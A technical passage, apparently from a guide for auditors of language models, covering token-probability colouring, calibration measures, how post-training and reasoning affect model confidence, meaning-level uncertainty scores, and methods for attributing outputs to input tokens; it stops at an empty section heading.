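Fixed thresholds exaggerate some differences and hide others. With LLM-FACETS' tiers, tokens with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.81 get different shades of green, while tokens at 0.19 and 0.0001 are both red. A service's settings can also move a token across a threshold. The toy model's "Canberra" is light green at T = 1, but dark green if the service reports probabilities after applying a temperature of 0.5. The same change moves "Sydney" from orange to red.

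The cut-off also determines how much of a text is highlighted. In Berry's comparison, 174 tokens fell below 70%, about a quarter of the two answers. A designer could instead colour the least probable tenth of each answer, but that rule would mark tokens even in an answer with no weak points. One set of thresholds also cannot serve every model. Lucas and colleagues warn that a low-probability token in GPT-4o does not mean the same as one in a smaller open-weight model, and that storing a model's weights at lower precision can also change what a low probability means.

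Colours showing token confidence are easier to interpret when each token fills a defined field. In an example from the documentation of ELI5, a Python library, a model extracts details of a table lamp into labelled fields. The colours show high confidence in the material, "metal", and much less in the price. The documentation describes a free-text summary as "harder to interpret".

In prose, many of the coloured tokens are punctuation and small words. The highest-entropy token in one of Berry's 449-token answers was "the", and Ma and colleagues give a comma as an example of a token that many others could replace. Hiding such tokens would reduce clutter but also remove some of the points where an answer could have changed direction. For example, GPT-4o wrote "and" with a probability of 49.3% where a full stop had a probability of 37.2%. If it had written the full stop, a display without punctuation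 would have hidden that choice. Punctuation also matters in code, where a bracket or line break can change what the program does.

Leaving out punctuation also changes averages. The toy model's answer "Canberra." has a mean logprob of −0.23 with the full stop and −0.36 without it, so omitting the full stop makes the same answer appear less confident. A tool that hides punctuation should state whether its averages still include it.

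### Two models side by side

LLMbench shows two answers side by side and has a "Diverge" button that jumps to positions where the models chose different tokens. In the Calvino example, it finds 281 such positions, although GPT-4o's answer has only 287 tokens. By token 26, Gemini was describing the essay's ideas, while GPT-4o was still placing the original lecture in Turin. Once one answer is offset from the other by a single token, nearly every later position differs, even where the wording is the same, so a count this close to the maximum is a poor measure of how much the answers disagree.

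Different tokenizers add to the problem. One model may treat "Queanbeyan" as a single token with a probability of 0.44, while another splits it into three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98. Both models give the word the same probability, but the first display shows it in yellow and the second shows it mostly in dark green. The second model's average token probability is also higher, at 0.79. Berry warns that token-level comparisons mix real differences in word choice with differences in tokenization.

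An auditor with two open-weight models can avoid both problems by scoring the same fixed text with each and adding up the logprobs within each word. The totals are comparable even when the models split the words differently. For closed models, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Signatures of Code*, compared sampled programs instead. They collected 1,000 programs per task in each run of a model, split them all with the same tokenizer, and trained a decision tree to tell two models apart by how often each token occurred. Frequent use of "print", for example, indicates verbose code. This method needs only text and reveals differences in coding habits, but it doesn't measure confidence.

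### Many answers at once

A coloured answer is only one sample from the model, and the alternatives listed beside each token don't show how the answer would have continued if the model had chosen them. After "Sydney", the toy model might have said that Sydney is the capital, or that people often mistake it for the capital. Running the same prompt many times shows how often the model gives each complete answer.

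*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool that overlays multiple samples from a model. When asked for the biography of an invented historical figure, a model named most of its characters "Elara" and reused the same sentence pattern. Each biography could look original on its own, and the repetition was visible only in the overlay.

GROVE first splits each answer at the spaces, because Reif and colleagues had no access to the model's tokenizer. It then links the words of each answer in a chain and merges words from different answers if they are identical or similar enough in meaning and context. The user can adjust the similarity threshold. Words that occur in more of the sampled answers appear larger. Counting these answers requires no logprobs, so the display works for any model an auditor can query.

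Merging the words that different answers share can create sentences that the model never wrote. If one answer is "Canberra is the seat of government" and another is "Sydney is the largest city", merging "is the" creates a path that reads "Canberra is the largest city". GROVE draws each real answer as one continuous line and keeps the original texts available in a list. Its slider for fading rare words makes the main pattern clearer, but an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour should leave it off.

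In three user studies, the graph helped people judge which set of answers was more varied, while a plain list worked better for questions about details. *LLM Token Tree*, a small public demonstration, combines sampling with token probabilities. It overlays up to 100 runs of GPT-4o-mini and can show the alternative tokens at each step.

Repeated sampling also helps separate changes in wording from changes in content. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus and varied only the phrasing. A token-confidence display of one answer could have drawn attention to uncertainty in the phrasing, even though the choice of god stayed the same.

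Repeating a prompt also gives a baseline for testing changes to its wording. Berry sent the Calvino prompt to Gemini five times, and the answers shared 42% of their words on average. Adding "step by step" to the prompt gave an answer that shared 41% of its words with the original answer. Someone who compared only those two answers might have attributed the difference to the new wording, even though repeating the same prompt changed the answer about as much.

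The number of samples limits what an overlay can show. An answer the model gives in 5% of runs will be missing from about 36% of sets of 20 samples. A larger sample reduces that risk, but no number of samples will expose a mistake the model makes every time. Ma and colleagues raise this objection to sampling methods in general, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can consistently give the same wrong answer.

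## What a token probability says about correctness

Likely tokens often produce true sentences, because models learn from text that contains many true statements. But a likely token can still make a sentence false, and true sentences can contain unlikely tokens.

### A harmless doubt and a confident error

Suppose a model writes "Construction of Canberra began in 1911". The right year is 1913. At the verb, the model gave "began" a probability of 0.35, "started" 0.33, "commenced" 0.30 and one other token 0.02. At the year, it gave "1911" a probability of 0.97 and "1913" the remaining 0.03. (The probabilities are invented.)

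| Token | Probability | Entropy in bits | Colour with LLM-FACETS' tiers | Factual problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "began" | 0.35 | 1.69 | Orange | None |
| "1911" | 0.97 | 0.19 | Dark green | Two years out |

The three verbs mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.98. If a tool counted them as one option, the entropy would fall from 1.69 to 0.14 bits. For the year, which has no competing wordings, the model gives a wrong token a high probability, and nothing in the distribution shows that the token is wrong. An auditor who checked only the orange word would miss this error.

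Llama 2's low probability for "Barack" as the name of a president is a real example of the first kind. Ma and colleagues contrast it with a question about the future of the universe, an unsolved problem in physics. The model had learned only one hypothesis and gave it a very high probability, so its answer seemed more reliable than the president's name when judged by token probability alone.

Confident errors are also common. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers had low certainty.

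### Calibration and ranking

To check calibration, the match between scores and how often answers are right, an auditor needs questions with known answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The auditor sorts N answers into M bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average score. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

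AUROC depends only on ranking. Over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the formula is

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An invented test with 100 answers shows how the two can disagree:

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap between score and accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
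| 0.85 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.195 |
| All | 100 | 44 | 0.44 | | 0.420 |

The scores are far too high. Their ECE is 0.42, which is very poor, and answers with a score of 0.75 are wrong nine times out of ten. But the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones well. The 44 right and 56 wrong answers form 2,464 pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 1,779 of them and ties in 526, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

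Replacing the three scores with 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 would correct the calibration without changing the order. Giving all 100 answers the same score of 0.44 would also bring the ECE to zero, but the score would then be useless for finding errors. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both properties:

| Scores given to the same 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
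|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.44 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An auditor who reviews the lowest-scoring answers needs scores that rank answers well, but one who takes a score above 0.8 to mean "usually right" also needs the scores to be calibrated.

### What training does to calibration

Research from 2022 and 2023 found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 recorded a higher expected calibration error (ECE) after the further training that turned the model into an assistant.

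Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. In pretraining, a model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose it gives its answers a probability of 0.7 on a group of yes/no questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Its average penalty is 0.696, which would fall to 0.673 if it lowered its confidence to 0.6. Training tends to find such improvements when they are easy to learn, and that removes the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. Their claim that real training reaches this point rests on weaker proofs and on experiments.

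Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually means training it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that an automatic check accepts. The reward favours the best answer and need not penalise excess confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained further on example conversations, and one with preference training on top. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training caused most of the miscalibration, at least in this model family.

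Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base and assistant versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured confidence by the probabilities of the four answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
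|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks whose turn it is, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the assistants without that format. Post-training alone raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03.

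The format matters more when an auditor asks a model whether an answer is right. The models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The difference, measured by the probability of the token "true", averaged 16 percentage points. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

In many assistants, the scores also lose their spread. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared up to 20 open-weight models and found that many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one answer letter for almost every question. Ordinary overconfidence can be corrected if wrong answers still get somewhat lower scores, as in the invented test above. When nearly every score is close to 1, the scores differ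 too little for a correction to help much. Müller and colleagues warn that ECE can hide this problem, because it looks good whenever the common score matches the model's overall accuracy. They therefore plot the distribution of scores alongside it.

Post-training can also make confidence depend on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on each paraphrase, while the chat model's answers varied more with the phrasing. An assistant's confidence on one prompt may therefore not hold for a paraphrase.

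The way developers measure progress is part of the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average, at 0.1 points. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), standard training will keep degrading calibration as long as evaluations don't measure it.

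### Models that reason before answering

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that models can become miscalibrated when they write out their reasoning before answering. To be calibrated under this theory, a model must be able to predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed. On a hard maths problem, it usually cannot do that until it has worked through the steps. As predicted, base models in their experiments were calibrated on maths questions when they answered at once and miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

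Training a model to reason can add to its overconfidence. Developers often reward only correct final answers, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this kind of training made models more confident and worsened their overconfidence on maths problems, where every model it evaluated had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally overconfident, and that deeper reasoning made this worse, especially on tasks where it did not improve accuracy.

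The effect differs between developers. In Müller and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the probability of the final answer letter became concentrated on that option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better, though their reasoning was much longer. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training details.

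Developers can also change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a calibration term, so that the reward was highest when a model gave the answer most likely to be right and accurately estimated its chance of being right. Models trained this way were as accurate as those given ordinary reasoning training and better calibrated, including on new kinds of task, where the ordinary reward had made calibration worse. The model writes this estimate in its answer, so the result does not show that the token probabilities also improved.

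### Rewriting the style of the input

Good calibration on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested this with fake-news detection. The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake, without training the models for the task. Each model answered "A" or "B", and the probability of that token served as its confidence. Since models tend to favour "A", the researchers varied which letter meant "real".

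The articles came from three collections: LUN (1,500 test articles), GossipCop (1,584) and PolitiFact (90). Each also had versions that an earlier team had rewritten with a language model, changing the style but not the claims. Fake articles imitated CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones imitated the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*, which gave four combinations. The results for LUN were:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, mean of four rewrites | Accuracy, worst rewrite | ECE, original | ECE, mean of four rewrites |
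|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

LLaMA-3-8B was almost perfectly calibrated on the original articles. On the rewritten articles, it was right about half the time, no better than chance, but remained highly confident. In all nine combinations of model and collection, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.23 to 0.35, and the worst rewrite pushed accuracy below 50 per cent.

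In a second comparison, which isolated the effect of tone, rewriting articles in an objective or neutral tone changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while a sensational or emotional tone raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. Singh and colleagues also used a lens to track confidence through the layers. On original articles, the models became overconfident in the upper layers, and the last few layers corrected this. The correction failed on the sensational and emotional versions.

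GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites in the tone comparison, and its sensational articles may be more alike than those by human writers. Singh and colleagues also could not rule out that the rewritten text would have made the models worse at any task. They suggest testing this by asking the models for the topic of the same articles. Whatever the cause, the confidence scores did not show that the models had started to fail. If a model will read text from people with a reason to mislead it, an auditor should also measure its calibration on manipulated text.

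### Scoring meanings instead of tokens

Semantic entropy deals with competing wordings by measuring the spread over meanings. The auditor asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If seven out of ten answers date the start of construction to 1913, two to 1911 and one to 1927, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Whether each answer uses "began" or "started" makes no difference.

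A simpler version, answer consistency, uses the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence, which is 0.7 here. Like other sampling methods, semantic entropy and answer consistency miss an error that the model repeats. The model that gives "1911" a probability of 0.97 would produce that year in all ten answers about 74 per cent of the time, and the semantic entropy would then be zero and the consistency 1. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found real examples of wrong answers with both high probability and low semantic entropy, even though the model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

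Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from 12 assistants and reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt, and scored them by four methods. Only consistency tracked correctness well. When asked to state their confidence, most models gave the same few high numbers whether or not they were right. When a model judged its own answer, the probability it gave to "true" was often close to 1, for the same reason that the probabilities of the answer letters had collapsed.

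Nakkiran and colleagues were less positive about consistency in assistants. They took 50 samples per question and found many assistants overconfident by this measure too. On school maths with written reasoning, the models were underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. The two teams used different tests. Müller and colleagues mainly measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if all the scores are too high or too low. Together, the results suggest that consistency remains informative after post-training, but that an auditor should check before treating a share of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance of being correct.

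*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) allows a direct comparison with plain probability, in models that answer questions about images. It computed the ECE of the answer's overall probability and of consistency, with and without written reasoning. These are its figures for the small model Gemma3-4B:

| Question set | Probability, no reasoning | Consistency, no reasoning | Probability, with reasoning | Consistency, with reasoning |
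|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Maths (MathVista) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Plain probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 combinations of model and question set when the model answered without reasoning, while consistency had the lowest in 13 of 16 when it reasoned first. The extra samples that consistency requires were therefore worth drawing mainly when the model reasoned first. The method with the lower ECE can still be poorly calibrated, since even 0.27 is a large error.

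Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, plus the compute for grouping them. Semantic entropy takes far more compute for long answers, because a tool first has to split them into claims. Müller and colleagues left it out of their benchmark for this reason. In their trials, the splitting often produced tens to hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims per answer, each of which needed a separate model call. They also note that existing evaluations of semantic entropy cover short factual answers and do not assess calibration, so the consistency figures are only indirect evidence about calibration.

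### Scoring claims from a single answer

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) avoids repeated sampling. At each token, it takes the most probable alternatives and uses a small language model to judge whether each one would preserve the meaning, contradict it or do neither. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, give the formula, which amounts to

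CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

where each P is the total probability of the alternatives in that group, including the token the model wrote. For "began", the three verbs count as the same meaning. If the remaining token is "ended", which contradicts them, the score is 0.98 instead of 0.35. In the toy model's answer about the Australian capital, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" contradict "Canberra", while "a" merely starts a different kind of sentence. Leaving "a" out raises the score for "Canberra" from 0.696 to 0.705. But the false year keeps its score of 0.97, because CCP can only use the alternatives that the model itself considered likely.

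The score for a whole claim is the product of its tokens' scores, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. An answer with 500 tokens at 0.98 each would score 0.00004, whether or not it was right. Müller and colleagues found that CCP was close to zero for long answers and had no useful relation to correctness. A single mistaken judgement by the small model could also dominate the product. These results are evidence against using CCP for whole answers, but they don't cover short, separate claims, where fewer scores are multiplied together.

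Answer length also distorts sums and averages of plain log-probabilities. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) used a small model's token scores to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. Summing the log-probabilities sent questions with long answers to the larger model regardless of answer quality, while averaging over-corrected and sent those with short answers. Using a quantile of the token scores, such as the lowest score, worked better, but no single quantile was best for every task.

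### When the plain score is good enough

Plain token probability works best when the whole answer is one token and the options are mutually exclusive, such as yes or no, a letter, or a category from a fixed list. Auditors then don't need to group different wordings of the same answer, and the probability comes with the answer without extra computation. For a base model on familiar kinds of question, the evidence supports treating this probability as a rough estimate of the chance that the answer is correct.

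When auditing an assistant model, the auditor should first test the score on questions with known answers, using the same prompt format and reasoning setting as in the audit. If almost all scores are near 1, sampling several answers is a better use of effort. If the scores are spread out and wrong answers tend to have lower ones, the auditor can use them to decide what to review first, or correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen to make the scores match the accuracy on the test questions. The test has to be large enough, because at 70 per cent accuracy, the accuracy measured in a bin of 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and in a bin of 100 it is still nearly 5.

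In ordinary prose, token probabilities can at most suggest what to check first. A low probability on a name, date or dose is a reason to check it sooner, but on a verb or comma it usually reflects a choice of wording. Confident errors are common, so a high probability on an important fact is no reason to skip the check. If the auditor can read the model's activations, a probe may find some errors that token probabilities don't reveal.

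## Tools that show which input tokens mattered

Auditors who find a wrong date or a doubtful recommendation in an answer often need to know which part of the prompt led to it. Attribution tools score each input token by its influence on the output and usually show the scores as shading over the prompt. The scores can come from attention weights, gradients, or changing a token and measuring how the output changes. These methods measure different things and can highlight different words in the same prompt.

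### Attention, gradients and altered prompts

An attention module consists of several heads, which gather information from earlier positions separately. A head computes a list of d numbers called a query, q, from the current position and another called a key, kⱼ, from each position j that it can read. The attention weight of position j is

αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

An attention head's weights add up to 1 and show how the head distributed its attention among the tokens, but not how much each token contributed, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector computed at that token's position. A weight of 0.5 on the vector (0.1, 0) adds 0.05 to the activation's first component, while a weight of 0.1 on (2, 0) adds 0.2.

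Large models can have thousands of attention heads, so a tool must also combine their weights. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean, the maximum and "rollout", which follows attention through successive layers. The rollout scores were almost uncorrelated with the other two.

Gradients and altered prompts both require a choice of output score, s. A convenient one is the log-odds of one answer over another, which is the difference between their logprobs. For "Canberra" over "Sydney" in the toy model, s is −0.36 − (−1.36), or 1. The gradient ∂s/∂xⱼ shows how s would respond to a tiny change in token j's embedding, xⱼ. Many tools multiply it by the embedding itself:

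gⱼ = xⱼ · ∂s/∂xⱼ

If "capital" had the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.1), its score would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The score estimates how far s would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming s changes linearly.

The third method, called occlusion or leave-one-out, removes the token and runs the model again:

Δⱼ = s(x) − s(x without token j)

Suppose that without "capital", the toy model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.6. The log-odds would be −1.10, so "capital" would score 1 − (−1.10) = 2.10. This effect is measured, but removing the word leaves the garbled prompt "The of Australia is", which may affect the model in other ways. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent, a method that substitutes plausible alternatives instead. Leave-one-out can also miss repeated evidence. If a prompt mentions Australia twice, removing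 either mention may change nothing, so both would score close to zero.

Researchers often compare attribution methods with a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether the output changes as much as the scores imply. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports tests of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gradient and attention methods did much worse on film reviews, where many words convey the sentiment, than on the other tasks. Attribution scores may therefore be least reliable when the evidence is spread across a long prompt. The paper's own method kept a large lead, so an independent comparison would be useful.

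### The dispute over attention weights

Attention maps take little compute to produce, and for years researchers presented them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether they are in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than with attention. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention and gradients had a τ of about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch, because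 it mixes information from the whole text into each position before the attention layer is applied.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found very different weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction essentially the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They argue that if both sets of weights go with the same output, neither shows why the model produced it. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words clearly indicate the disease and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

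Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any actual model would produce the alternatives. The network can also combine 179 numbers, one for each token in an average IMDb review, into one prediction in many ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

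They also checked whether the tasks needed attention. On two news datasets, giving every token the same weight worked almost as well as learned attention, so those datasets could not settle the question. For the other tasks, they trained new models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. They succeeded, though the attention weights differed less from the originals than when Jain and Wallace altered them separately for each text. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

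| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (short reviews) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, while the alternative weights did badly on three, so learned attention carries information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that models with different attention can make nearly the same predictions, and they say this should give pause to anyone looking for one faithful explanation.

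Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one describes what produced the output. An auditor needs a faithful explanation, and neither paper shows that attention provides one. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports later experiments with people, using only tasks where attention correlated well with feature importance. It still concludes that attention maps are unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. Increasing trust is a different goal from faithfulness, since a misleading map could also increase trust.

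Newer evidence from transformers is also unfavourable to attention maps. Chlenski and colleagues found that one model's attention explained a median of only 0.2% of the variation in how removing parts of a prompt affected another model. Attention maps can suggest which tokens to test, but the test itself should change the prompt.

### Tracing contributions through the model

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a viewer that traces a prediction back through the layers of an open-weight model. It draws a graph whose nodes are activations and whose lines are the attention heads and MLPs that contributed most. Clicking on an attention line shows which head was mainly responsible. It also shows a contribution map next to the attention map, because a high attention weight doesn't always mean a large contribution.

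The graph uses a method from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. After one run of the model, the software starts at the final activation and splits it into the vectors that went into the sum. It divides attention further, by head and source token. For each vector z in a sum y, it computes

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's numbers. A vector's importance is its share of the total proximity. The software drops everything below a threshold that the user sets, then repeats the process from each remaining activation until it reaches the embeddings.

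In the toy model, the last activation (2, 1) is the sum of (2, 0) and the MLP's output (0, 1). These two terms have proximities of 2 and 1, so the MLP's importance is 1/3. The same rule gives the importance of the earlier steps, with each attention output treated as one vector. The table compares each step's importance with its direct contribution to the log-odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney".

| Step | Adds | Importance | Contribution to "Canberra" over "Sydney" |
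|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, MLP | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Layer 2, attention | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Layer 1, MLP | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, attention | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

The graph would omit both layer 1 modules at any threshold, even though "Canberra" and "Sydney" would have tied without their additions. At a threshold of 0.2, it would include layer 2's attention, although that step raised both cities' scores equally. This example may exaggerate the problem because it uses only two numbers per activation. But the formula is the same in a real model, and it measures how much of the sum a vector makes up, regardless of which answers the auditor wants to compare.

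The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so the graph can show that a head brought in information from "Australia" but not why the head attended to that token. Since the method changes nothing in the model, the graph is a hypothesis about causes that an auditor still has to test, for example by activation patching.

Ferrando and Voita compared their method with published patching results for GPT-2 Small. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their graphs mostly contained the heads that patching had found, plus general-purpose heads that were active for almost every prompt. Subtracting the results for similar sentences with three different names removed these extra heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both methods, also notes that Ferrando and Voita's method tends to find more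 generic components and larger circuits than patching. Unlike patching, though, their method needs no matched pair of prompts, and they report that it took 5 seconds for 50 examples, against 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 by default, and users can add other open models. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Some newer tools build graphs from labelled features instead of attention heads and MLPs.

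### When the service returns only text

Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) needs no activations or logprobs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, designed it for auditors who can only send prompts and read answers. Because answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, DBSA compares two sets of answers instead of two single ones:

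1. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt at a temperature of 1.
2. Choose a word or punctuation mark and ask another language model for about three close substitutes. For "accused", these were "alleged", "charged" and "indicted".
3. Put one substitute into the prompt and sample 40 more answers.
4. Convert every answer into an embedding, in this case a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole answer.
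5. Measure how far apart the two sets are, using the energy distance.
6. Compute a p-value from 500 random splits of the pooled 80 answers, as in logprob tracking.
7. Repeat for the other substitutes and positions, then average the distances and p-values for each word.

With Y for the original answers and Y′ for the new ones, the energy distance is

E = 2 × mean d(Y, Y′) − mean d(Y, Y) − mean d(Y′, Y′)

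where d is the cosine distance between two embeddings. If answers from different sets were 0.30 apart on average, and answers within the sets 0.20 and 0.22 apart, E would be 0.60 − 0.42, or 0.18. Subtracting the distances within each set removes the ordinary variation between answers.

In a contract example, "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had large effects, while "product" and "governed" had little. In a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. That would be a good reason to investigate further. In a description of a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues read this as confirmation that the model was stable, but the test could also have missed a real effect. Averaging the p-values makes a miss more likely. If one substitute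 had a p-value of 0.001 and two had 0.5, the average of 0.33 would hide the substitute that changed the answers.

The scores also depend on the choice of substitutes. A close synonym tests whether the model is sensitive to wording, so a word that conveys an essential fact can score low if the synonym preserves that fact. Other substitutes change the facts. In a prompt about insider trading, the substitutes for "trading" included "market manipulation", which is a different offence.

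That prompt has 36 words and punctuation marks. With three substitutes for each one, DBSA needs 108 altered prompts. At 40 answers per prompt, that makes 4,320 answers, plus 40 for the original. The published algorithm draws new answers to the original for every comparison, which brings the total to 8,640. A 500-word prompt would require about 60,000 answers even if the auditor reused the original set. Testing only names, numbers and other words of interest would make the method practical.

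Leave-one-out needs far fewer queries if the service returns logprobs and the answer is a single token such as "yes". It takes one query for the original prompt and one for each part removed, plus a few repeats to allow for noise.

### Using an open model in place of a closed one

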